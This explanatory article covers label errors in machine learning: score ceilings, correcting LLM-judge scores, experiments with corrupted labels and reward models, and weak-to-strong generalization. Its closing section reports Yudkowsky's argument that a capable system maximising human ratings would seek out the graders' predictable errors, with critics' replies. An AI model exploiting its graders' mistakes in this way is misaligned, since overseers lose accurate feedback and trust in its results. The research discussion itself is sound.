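When training and test labels come from one source, the same error rate can affect a score twice. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2019) claims that a network large enough to memorise every wrong label in its training set makes mistakes on new cases at the same rates as the grader made them in the training labels. A predictor that copies the label of the most similar training case would behave this way. If 20% of the training labels are wrong at random, it copies a wrong label 20% of the time.

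With two classes and 20% errors in each, the network is therefore right on 80% of new cases. Its mistakes come from errors in the training labels, which are independent of the errors in the test labels, so the formula for independent errors applies:

| | Clean test labels | Test labels with 20% random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Network that has memorised its noise | 0.80 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 |

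A developer who saw only the score of 0.68 would underestimate the network's accuracy by 12 points. She would also underestimate the benefit of better training, which could raise true accuracy by 20 points but her test score by only 12.

Chen and colleagues checked the claim on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They corrupted labels at random, trained a 110-layer network on half the images and tested it on the other half. With ten classes, two wrong labels match only one time in nine, so the predicted score becomes (1 − *e*)² + *e*²/9. The measured scores followed this curve closely, though some fell slightly below it, as expected of a network that makes some mistakes even with clean labels. The formula describes a bad case, since a smaller network trained for fewer rounds matched more of the correct labels than the formula predicts.

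They also reversed the calculation to estimate the label error rate from the score. With two classes, a score of 0.68 implies that 20% of the labels are wrong. But this estimate is correct only if wrong labels account for the whole shortfall. A network that was right on 68% of cases would get the same score with perfect test labels.

One method for cleaning a dataset keeps a case only if its label matches the prediction of a network that was not trained on that case. In the two-class example, 64 of every 68 labels kept are correct, so the share of wrong labels falls from 20% to about 6%, but the filter also discards a fifth of the correct labels. If the grader's errors are systematic, the network can learn to reproduce them, and the filter then keeps those wrong labels.

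### Ceilings for numeric labels

Numeric labels such as laboratory measurements limit scores in a similar way. Developers often report R², the share of the variance in the labels that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between predictions and labels) / (variance of the labels)

Suppose each label is the true value plus a random error that averages zero and is independent of the true value. The variance of the labels is then the true variance plus the error variance. A perfect predictor gives the true value every time, so it misses each label by exactly the error in that label, and its R² is:

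maximum R² = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

If the true values have a standard deviation of 1.0 and the label errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the maximum measured R² is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80. If an imperfect predictor's mistakes are independent of the label errors, its measured R² is 0.80 times its true R², so a true R² of 0.90 becomes a measured 0.72.

Mervin, Trapotsi and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Random Forest improves bioactivity predictions close to the classification threshold*, report an estimate of this ceiling by Kramer and colleagues for binding constants, which measure how tightly a compound binds to a protein. The data came from many laboratories and were pooled in the public database ChEMBL. Kramer and colleagues used repeated measurements to estimate an error with a standard deviation of 0.54 on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a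 tenfold difference, and a maximum R² of 0.81 on large datasets.

The ceiling depends on the range of true values in the test as well as on the assay's error. If a project tests only similar compounds, whose true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, an assay error of 0.5 lowers the maximum R² to 0.50. Mervin and colleagues cite a calculation by Brown, Muchmore and Hajduk showing that, for compounds spanning only two logarithmic units, the correlation between predictions and measurements could not exceed roughly 0.8 even with an error of about 0.3. An R² of 0.6 could therefore be impossible on a narrow set of compounds, even though it could be a poor result on a varied one.

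These ceilings limit the measured score, but a predictor can still come closer to the true value than a single measurement does, because random errors in the training labels tend to average out. The ceilings also hold only if the predictor's inputs give no information about the label errors. If one laboratory always measures too high and the predictor can identify that laboratory's compounds, it can learn the offset and score above the ceiling.

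### Correcting a score with known error rates

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that when a judge favours long answers, subtracting the effect of length can make the results worse. On a dataset of machine-written summaries, human quality scores also rose with length, with a correlation of 0.79, and adjusting for length made it harder to pick out the best summaries. On a set of chatbot answers, the method recovered 58% of the top two answers without the adjustment and 52% with it. The adjustment helped only where the true labels did not also rise with length, and a developer needs reference labels to check this.

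With reference labels, she can measure the judge's two error rates and solve the earlier formula for the true accuracy:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − false-positive rate) / J

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It dates from 1978, when it was used to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. If a judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones, and it passes 87% of a model's answers, the estimated share of correct answers is (0.87 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.95.

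Dividing by J magnifies any mistake in the inputs. If the developer believed the false-negative rate was 0.15 instead of 0.1, she would divide by 0.55 and get an accuracy of 104%. Lee and colleagues therefore give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both error rates. In their simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 reference labels, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The corrected intervals can be wide. When Lee and colleagues used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous models' answers, the 95% intervals for six models' win rates were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

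The developer could also ignore the judge and score the model on her reference labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than this direct score, assuming an unlimited supply of judged answers. If the judge's two error rates are equal, J must be at least 0.71. A judge with error rates of 10% qualifies, but only for models with a true accuracy between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although one did on an easier benchmark.

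The Rogan–Gladen estimator is attractive mainly because a developer can measure the judge's error rates once and apply them to every new model. For this to work, the judge must err at the same rates on every model, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports cases where it does not. One comparison used Mistral Large to judge the answers of two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49).

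On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied and a test for a difference in J was inconclusive, but the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. One possible remedy is to let the judge's error rates differ between kinds of output, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does in its maximum-likelihood estimate, but this requires information about the rates for each kind.

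### Prediction-powered inference

A developer can avoid assumptions about the judge's errors altogether by measuring how far they shift each model's score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general method. The developer scores a large number of cases with proxy labels and a small random sample with both proxy and reference labels, and computes:

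corrected score = average proxy score on the large set − average of (proxy score − true score) on the sample

For the 95% model in the earlier example, the proxy score is 9 points too low on average, so the correction raises it from 86% to 95%. For the 92% model, it is 6 points too high, so the correction lowers it from 98% to 92%. This restores the true ranking, even though the grader also makes every mistake the 92% model makes.

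The method requires the reference cases to be a random sample of the cases that matter, and the grader must not have learned from their reference labels. The correction would be wrong if experts checked only the easy answers, or if a developer reused one model's correction for another. For example, a judge that misgrades 10% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones underrates a model with 60% accuracy by 2 points and one with 95% accuracy by 9. Applying the first model's correction to the second would give 88%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator would still give 95%, because the judge's error rates have not changed.

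The uncertainty comes from both sets of cases. With *n* reference labels and *N* other proxy-labelled cases, the squared standard error is:

variance of (proxy score − true score) / *n* + variance of proxy score / *N*

When *N* is large, the second term almost vanishes. The method then improves on using the reference labels alone only if the difference between proxy and true scores varies less than the true score itself. For an accurate model, the difference often varies more. The 95% model is wrong on 5% of cases, whereas the proxy label is wrong on 10%. Separating this model from the 92% model by two standard errors would take about 1,300 reference labels with this method, but only about 540 if the developer ignored the proxy labels.

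*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem with a weight that moves the estimate towards the one from the reference labels alone when the proxy labels are poor. With the best weight and enough data, the estimate is at least as precise as the one from the reference labels alone. The next table compares the methods' approximate standard errors, in percentage points. In this example, the judge has error rates of 10% and marks 20,000 answers, and experts also mark 200 random answers.

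| Method | Model with 95% true accuracy | Model with 60% true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference labels alone | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The judge helps a great deal with the 60% model but very little with the 95% model. When J is close to zero, even the weighted method can give misleading estimates. In Fiedler's biology comparison, which used separate reference labels for each model, the method correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 15 points when the true lead was 4.8, and the 95% interval excluded the true value.

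### How much labelling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat the best-weighted version when scores are pass or fail and experts label a random sample. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited judged answers, the judge is worth as much as multiplying the number of reference labels by:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

For the judge in the table, ρ² is 0.25 with the 95% model and 0.63 with the 60% model, so the multipliers are 1.3 and 2.7.

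Their main theorem concerns a judge whose verdicts agree with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. In that case ρ² cannot exceed one half and the multiplier cannot exceed 2. An evaluation that needs 1,000 reference labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with such a judge, however many answers the judge marks.

The limit arises because a good model makes few mistakes and the judge makes at least as many. Suppose a model gets 5% of answers wrong, and the judge rejects all of these but also rejects an equal number of correct ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, and the multiplier is 1.9. A judge that passed 95% of answers at random would do much worse. It would agree with the truth on 90.5% of cases and give the right average score, but its J would be zero and it would save no labels.

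Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible multiplier for real models on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a chatbot test with expert verdicts. It stayed below 2 except when the strongest judges marked Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU it was often far lower. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it marks. Replacing the pass-or-fail verdicts with the judge's probabilities raised the multiplier somewhat, but it stayed below 2 for models as good as the judge.

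The limit is less strict when judging is easier than doing the task. In prediction-powered inference, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can make a set of reference labels as useful as one up to four times its size. Judging might be easier where a solution is hard to find but easy to check, or where a company has enough data to train a specialised judge. The theorem also covers human graders, so if a majority vote of crowdworkers is less accurate than the model they are marking, their labels can at most halve the number of expert labels the developer needs.

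## Experiments that corrupt labels in supervised learning

In experiments that corrupt training labels and test on clean ones, image classifiers can learn well even when most of the training labels are randomly wrong. They usually lose more accuracy to human mistakes than to random errors at the same rate.

### Fitting random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) tested whether neural networks can fit labels that carry no information. The experimenters replaced a chosen share of the labels on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs with random classes. The networks fitted the whole training set at every level of corruption, with the same training settings as for the true labels. As the corrupted share approached 100%, their error rate on the test photographs rose to 90%, the rate for guessing among ten classes.

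On the classical account, a predictor generalises because its training can reach only a limited range of simple functions. Such a predictor could not fit random labels, so the developer could tell from a high training error that something was wrong. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from the experiment that networks have no such limited range, even though they do well on new photographs after training on true labels. Regularisation (techniques that restrain a network, such as penalising large weights) made little difference, and most networks still fitted the random labels very closely. A developer therefore cannot judge her labels by whether a network fits them.

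Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) obtained a more encouraging result in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. For every correctly labelled image from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they added 100 images with random labels. A network trained on this mixture still classified more than 90% of the test digits correctly.

If the random labels fall evenly on the ten digits, about 10 of each 100 are right by chance. Each group of 101 labels, one correct and 100 random, then has 11 for the right digit and 10 for each of the nine wrong digits. About 89% of the labels are wrong, but the right digit is still the most common, with 10.9% of the labels against 9.9% for each wrong digit. This lead is so small that, among images that look alike to the network, it takes about 8,500 labels before the right digit leads a particular wrong digit by two standard errors. Accordingly, Rolnick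 and colleagues found that the training set has to grow with the number of wrong labels per right one.

The amount of data also explains how this result fits with the earlier one. When 99% of CIFAR-10's labels are random, only 500 original labels are left, which is too few for the network to learn from.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, study errors spread evenly across the wrong classes. They prove that with *K* classes, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as data accumulates, without any correction, as long as the share of wrong labels is below (*K* − 1)/*K*. For ten classes the limit is 90%, just above the rate in the MNIST experiment. The limit is lower when errors favour one wrong class, because that class can outnumber the correct one at a lower error rate. Rolnick and colleagues still report high accuracy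 with errors biased towards easily confused classes.

### Shared patterns before individual errors

Networks learn correct and wrong labels at different speeds. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compared training on real and random data, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones.

*Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, explains why networks fit correct labels before wrong ones. At each small training step, each example pushes the network's weights in the direction that would lower its own loss. Photographs of cats labelled "cat" push in similar directions, so their effects add up. Photographs of cats labelled "ship", "truck" and "frog" push in conflicting directions and largely cancel out. Once the network fits most of the correct labels, those examples have little loss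 left to reduce, so the wrongly labelled examples begin to dominate and the network memorises their labels.

Consistent with this explanation, networks in the random-label experiment began to fit scrambled photographs sooner than real photographs with random labels. This is probably because real photographs of the same class resemble each other, which makes conflicting labels harder to fit.

Many methods for learning from noisy labels rely on networks tending to fit correct labels before wrong ones. Early in training, the examples with small losses are therefore mostly correctly labelled. Cordeiro and Carneiro (2020) call using this pattern the small-loss trick in *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*. In co-teaching, two networks train side by side and each selects small-loss examples for the other. DivideMix splits the training set by loss and treats the high-loss examples as unlabelled.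 Loss does not separate correct from wrong labels perfectly, because hard examples with correct labels can have large losses and some wrongly labelled examples have small ones.

### Errors that people make

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) replaced artificial errors with human ones in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the CIFAR-10 training photographs. Three workers labelled each photograph, and all three agreed on 60% of the photographs. Individual labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority vote 9% of the time.

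Wei and colleagues also built a "worst" set, in which 40% of the labels are wrong. It uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers gave one. The set is a demanding test, but no real grader would produce it, because selecting the wrong labels requires knowing the right ones.

The workers mostly confused similar classes, such as trucks with cars or one animal with another. Some photographs were also much more likely to mislead them than others of the same class. Wei and colleagues sorted the photographs in each class into five groups by appearance and found that the pattern of errors differed between groups. They then made synthetic labels by mislabelling photographs in each class at random, with each class mistaken for each other class as often as in the human labels. With these labels, the pattern of errors was nearly the same in all five groups. A statistical test firmly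 rejected the hypothesis that the human errors, like the synthetic ones, depended only on a photograph's class.

The next table gives test accuracy, in per cent, for the "worst" labels and their synthetic counterpart.

| Training method | Clean labels | 40% synthetic errors | 40% human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.9 | 86.7 | 77.7 |
| Forward correction | 93.0 | 86.9 | 79.8 |
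| Co-teaching+ | 92.4 | 85.9 | 83.3 |
| DivideMix | 95.4 | 92.9 | 92.6 |

With standard training, the synthetic errors lowered accuracy by 6 points and the human errors lowered it by 15. The relative difference was even larger with the majority-vote labels, which are closer to what a developer would use. Human errors in 9% of those labels lowered accuracy by 5 points, while synthetic errors at the same rate lowered it by less than 1.

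Forward correction adjusts the training loss using the rates at which each class is mislabelled as another, and assumes these rates are the same for every photograph in a class. It gained only 2 points on the human labels, which violate that assumption. The synthetic labels satisfy it, but the method gained almost nothing on them, probably because the right class was already the most common label for most kinds of photograph.

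DivideMix did almost equally well with either kind of error. It also led with clean labels, so part of its lead comes from using two networks and blending training images. But it lost only about 3 points when 40% of the labels were wrong, so its handling of suspect labels seems to have helped too.

Human errors are not always worse than synthetic ones. On CIFAR-10, ELR, a method that discourages memorisation, did slightly better with human errors than with synthetic ones at every error rate. Wei and colleagues also had workers relabel CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 40% of the new labels were wrong. With these labels, standard training lost only 1.2 points more to human errors than to synthetic ones, and several robust methods did slightly better with the human errors.

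Some of the supposed errors in CIFAR-100 are also defensible. Several photographs officially labelled "flatfish" show a man holding a flatfish, and workers tended to choose "man" instead.

Wei and colleagues found that networks memorise human labelling errors more readily than synthetic ones, and they attribute this to people making mistakes on ambiguous or misleading images. If most people would mistake a certain kind of truck for a car, the wrong labels follow a consistent pattern. The gradient updates from those images then add up instead of cancelling, and the network can learn the mistake early in training.

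### Early stopping and the validation labels

Because networks tend to learn correct labels first, a developer can limit memorisation by stopping training early. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* found that some forms of regularisation also hinder memorisation while still letting the network learn real patterns. But the developer uses the validation score to decide when to stop training, and errors in the validation labels can make that score peak at the wrong time.

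Suppose a network sorts examples into two classes. It is 90% accurate after 10 rounds of training but 87% accurate after 30, because by then it has begun to reproduce wrong training labels. If 10% of the validation labels are also wrong, and those errors are random, the formula for independent errors gives expected validation scores of 82% after 10 rounds and 79.6% after 30. The developer therefore correctly keeps the earlier version. Random errors in the validation labels make the scores less precise, but they don't change which version has the highest expected score.

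Suppose instead that the errors are systematic and the same engineer graded the training and validation sets. As the network learns to repeat her errors, the share of validation cases that both she and the network get wrong rises from 2% after 10 rounds to 6% after 30. The validation scores become 84% and 89%, so the developer keeps the later version, even though it is less accurate.

Reference labels for the validation set would prevent this mistake. Several methods that Cordeiro and Carneiro review need a small clean validation set to choose settings or to learn how much weight to give each training example. A developer who has only proxy labels should not expect to match the results of those methods.

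### Reward models trained on corrupted preferences

Reward models also tolerate a lot of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 8,700 comparisons from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people compare two answers on a seven-level scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their reward model scores each answer and learns the cut-offs that turn a difference in scores into one of the seven levels.

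The researchers either replaced a share of the ratings with levels drawn uniformly at random or moved a share one level up or down with equal probability. They then tested the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Share of ratings corrupted | Random ratings | Ratings shifted by one level |
|---|---|---|
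| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.829 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.846 |

If one answer is truly better, a random rating still favours it three times in seven, favours the other answer three times in seven, and is a tie once in seven. With half the ratings replaced, about 71% of these comparisons still favour the better answer, 21% favour the worse one and 7% become ties. The reward model that scored 0.757 was therefore trained on data with about a fifth of the preferences reversed. With three quarters of the ratings replaced, 57% of the preferences favour the better answer and 32% the worse one, and the reward model still scored 0.722.

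Afsharrad and colleagues say that performance with 25% random ratings matches the clean baseline. It does on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, where the score was 0.655 against 0.654, but on RewardBench the score fell by 4 points. It is unclear whether this fall is real, because they give only one figure for each setting, without error bars, and the scores for shifted ratings vary by about as much without a consistent trend.

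Shifting every rating by one level had no clear effect, for several reasons. A shift can turn a slight preference into a tie or vice versa, but it can never reverse a preference. Upward and downward shifts also cancel out on average, except at the ends of the scale. The model's learned cut-offs can adjust to the wider spread of ratings. RewardBench results depend only on which answer scores higher, so they would not reflect a loss of precision about how much better one answer is.

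The direction of each of these shifts was random, so the experiment tested random errors. Afsharrad and colleagues nevertheless call the shifts "systematic" and present them as a model of annotators who consistently over- or underrate the strength of a preference. If a grader gave one extra level to whichever answer was longer, the errors would not cancel out, and the reward model could learn to favour length.

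### Error rates in public preference data

To judge which of these corruption levels are realistic, researchers need to know how often the labels in actual preference datasets are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated this with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that a model's predictions contradict. The flagged shares varied enormously:

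| Dataset | Who graded | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These are shares of suspicious labels, which nobody has confirmed as errors by regrading. A model that could not predict the preferences would contradict about half of them, so the figures for HH-RLHF and SHP may reflect close or subjective comparisons, or a weak model, as much as wrong labels. The low figures may be too low, because Cleanlab, like any filter based on a model's predictions, misses mistakes that the model has learned to reproduce.

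This second problem affects the experiments that use these datasets. Pan and colleagues treat HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF as clean because of the low rates, then corrupt the training labels and test on the original ones. This test measures how well a method recovers the original graders' judgements, which in UltraFeedback came from a language model.

### Methods for errors that depend on the case

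Preference errors are probably more common when two answers are close in quality, so two methods from 2026 let the chance of an error vary from case to case.

Pan and colleagues' first method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar answers and discards the labels that fit worst. For example, it is likely to discard a low label if the model gives similar answers high scores. The developer sets the share of labels to keep. The best share was roughly one minus the error rate, which the developer would have to estimate. After Pan and colleagues flipped some of the training labels, SelectiveRM raised R² on the original test labels from 0.09 to 0.31 for HelpSteer and from 0.64 to 0.77 for PKU-SafeRLHF.

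SelectiveRM depends on wrong labels standing out from their neighbours. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when errors follow the same patterns as correct labels. For instance, a grader who overrates every confident answer produces labels that are consistent with one another.

The other method uses a few clean labels to find errors of this kind. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) set aside 5% of the training labels as clean, as if experts had checked them. A small network estimates two error rates for each answer, one if the answer is good and one if it is bad. Training adjusts these rates until the labels corrected with them match the clean labels on similar answers. The reward model then trains with Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss, using each answer's error rates.

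The experimenters made the errors depend on the case by training a separate reward model on clean labels and using its scores to set each label's chance of being wrong. They corrupted the validation labels in the same way, so no method could use clean labels to decide when to stop training. The next table shows R² on the original test labels. TrainRef is the strongest of the earlier methods that use a clean set.

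| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Corrected loss with one error rate for all cases | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| TrainRef | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

A negative R² means the reward model did worse than giving every answer the average score. Replacing the separate estimates with a single error rate removed nearly half of CleanRM's gain over no correction on HelpSteer and about three quarters on PKU-SafeRLHF. CleanRM's lead over SelectiveRM, which uses no clean labels, was much smaller, at 2 to 6 points of R².

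The gains carried over to language models trained with these reward models. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters had a HarmBench safety score of 0.79 when trained with CleanRM's rewards and 0.67 when trained with uncorrected ones.

CleanRM's lead may partly reflect how the experimenters made the errors. Each label's chance of being wrong depended on a reward model's score, and another network trained on similar data can probably estimate that pattern more easily than the pattern in a person's errors. This is still a harder test than those used for many other methods. Afsharrad and colleagues tested their reward model only on random errors, and Natarajan and colleagues used only random flips in their experiments with the original corrected loss.

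### From artificial errors to real graders

When researchers corrupt labels and change nothing else, they can attribute any loss of accuracy to the errors they added. They can also raise the error rate gradually to find the rate at which a method fails. But their results hold for the pattern of errors they chose, and don't show which pattern a real grader follows.

In Wei and colleagues' experiment, standard training on CIFAR-10 was 4 to 9 points more accurate with synthetic labels than with human ones, even though the synthetic labels matched the human ones in overall error rate and in how often each class was mislabelled as each other class. The gap was only about 1 point on CIFAR-100, so a developer can't correct a result obtained with synthetic errors by subtracting a fixed amount.

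A researcher can measure how her own grader's errors affect a predictor if she has both the grader's labels and reference labels for the same training cases. Wei and colleagues could do this because CIFAR already had trusted labels when they paid people to label it again. Researchers can also get errors they didn't design by having a weaker model label the training data.

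## Experiments in which a weaker model supplies the labels

When a small model labels training data for a larger one, the labels contain mistakes that researchers didn't deliberately add. Most are systematic, because they come from patterns the small model failed to learn. Researchers who keep the true labels can see which of these mistakes the larger model repeats. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used this arrangement to study how people might one day train models more capable than themselves, with the small model in the role of the people and the larger one in the role of the more capable model.

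### Design and scoring

The experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model (that is, train it further) on part of a dataset with true labels. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher labels another part of the dataset, which it has not seen.
3. The researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model on the teacher's labels. This model is the student. They also fine-tune a second copy of the large model on true labels, and its accuracy is the ceiling.
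4. They score all three models on held-out cases with true labels.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the possible improvement over the teacher that the student achieves:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

In one of the smaller experiments, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which got 56.6% of the test images right. The student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a network that had learned from unlabelled images. It scored 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on true ones:

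PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 = 41.5%

A weaker version of DINO scored 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on true ones, for a PGR of 57.8%. Its PGR is higher than the stronger version's, although it got fewer images right, because PGR is relative to each student's own ceiling, its score with true labels. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its teacher, and it is unstable when the ceiling is close to the teacher's score. If the ceiling is only 2 points above the teacher, one point of student accuracy changes PGR by 50 points.

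### Results by type of task

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. The table gives the results of ordinary training on the teacher's labels.

| Task | "True" label | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | The dataset's answer, one of two | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students |
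| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | A person's choice between two answers | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

PGR rose with the size of the student on the language tasks but fell on chess, where some students with much weaker teachers solved fewer puzzles than the same model without fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues improved the chess results by having each model label fresh puzzles for a slightly larger one. This method helped little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

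The low PGR for reward modelling is hard to interpret because the "true" labels are people's choices, which are also proxy labels. A large model trained directly on those choices can learn the graders' habits, which raises its measured accuracy. This may raise the ceiling and lower PGR even if the models judge answers equally well. PGR rose by 10 to 20 points when the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the answers, without using people's choices.

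On the language tasks, the most effective method was a *confidence loss*, which partly replaces the teacher's label with the student's own answer. The training target for each case becomes:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's answer

The student's answer counts as 1 or 0. For the largest students, α, the weight on that answer, rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 20% chance of being true and the student classifies it as true. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80. If the teacher's probability were zero, the target would still be 0.75. The teacher's labels therefore have most influence early in training, when the student is learning what the task is, and much less when the two disagree later.

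With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made results slightly worse for smaller students, presumably because their own answers were less reliable, and it did not help on every dataset. It also requires some knowledge of the true labels, because the researchers had balanced the classes and set the student's cut-off so that half the cases in each batch counted as positive.

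Burns and colleagues checked their methods against true labels many times during development, which a developer with labels only from a weak model could not do. But they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout the project, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from tuning the methods to the test data.

### How far students copy their teachers

In ordinary training, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. With two classes, this means the teacher also made more than half of the student's mistakes. The earlier formula for shared errors gives their agreement as *A* − *e* + 2*s*, which exceeds the teacher's accuracy, 1 − *e*, only if the shared mistakes, *s*, are more than half of the student's, 1 − *A*.

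Suppose a teacher is right on 60% of cases, and the student agrees with 90% of its right labels and 70% of its wrong ones. These values are rough readings from the curves that Burns and colleagues published for one language task. The student is then wrong on 34% of all cases, made up of 6% where the teacher is right and 28% where the teacher is also wrong.

A student can make the same mistake as its teacher without copying it, because some cases are hard for every model. The same large model trained on true labels would also share some of the teacher's mistakes. The agreement curves do not show how often this happens, so they cannot be used to separate copied mistakes from ones the student would have made anyway.

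There is other evidence, however, that students copy their teachers' errors. The confidence loss reduced agreement mainly where the teacher was wrong, so the student could have avoided some of those mistakes. In reward modelling, when the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Since the student had not yet seen any example twice, the decline probably came from learning regular patterns in the teacher's errors, not from memorising individual labels.

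The decline also makes it harder to decide when to stop training. On the language tasks, choosing the stopping point with true labels gave a PGR about 10 points higher than choosing it with the teacher's labels. The developer in the earlier example, who used one engineer's marks for both training and validation, had the same problem.

The researchers found no significant improvement from three methods intended for random errors: a loss designed to tolerate noisy labels, stronger penalties on large weights, and extra random errors in the teacher's labels.

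Larger students agreed with fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did on all three kinds of task, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting one another's errors when the training data is limited. Larger students probably also make fewer mistakes overall, which would reduce the overlap even if they copied the teacher just as much.

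Training on a weak teacher's labels can also make the correct labels easier to extract from a model's internal activations. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear classifier fitted to the original model's activations with true labels was 72% accurate on average. A classifier fitted in the same way after the model was fine-tuned on the teacher's labels reached 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%.

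### Simulated patterns of error

Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of errors matters by building artificial teachers. They gave each teacher only some of a language model's internal features for a set of science questions and gave the student all of them, so the student could reproduce the teacher's errors exactly. The student performed almost no better than the teacher.

They then replaced the teacher's labels with true labels flipped at random to give the same error rate. The student was now much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the labels of a teacher with 300 features, the student recovered roughly that teacher's original accuracy, averaging out the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

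In another set of experiments, the researchers flipped the labels of particular kinds of case, such as the longest prompts, again matching a real teacher's error rate. Results varied widely between error patterns. Students learned the errors on long prompts much faster than they learned a real teacher's errors. When the errors were random, students' accuracy often improved throughout training.

In the most extreme test, every prompt included an added sentence that gave the teacher's label as someone's opinion. The student could then reproduce every label, right or wrong, by repeating the opinion. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.2% with ordinary training and about 5% with the confidence loss, compared with around 20% and 80% respectively on the original tasks.

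### The dispute over predictable errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that human graders' systematic errors will mislead capable learners. In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, he writes that graders make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best prediction of their ratings therefore includes the errors, and a powerful system that maximised those ratings would seek out cases where the graders are wrong. The dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses this argument, which concerns errors that are not random from the developer's point of view.

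Critics reply that networks tolerate label errors better than this suggests. They cite Rolnick and colleagues' digit classifiers, which stayed accurate when the wrong labels tended to be digits easily confused with the right ones, and the finding that larger student models copy fewer of a weak teacher's mistakes.

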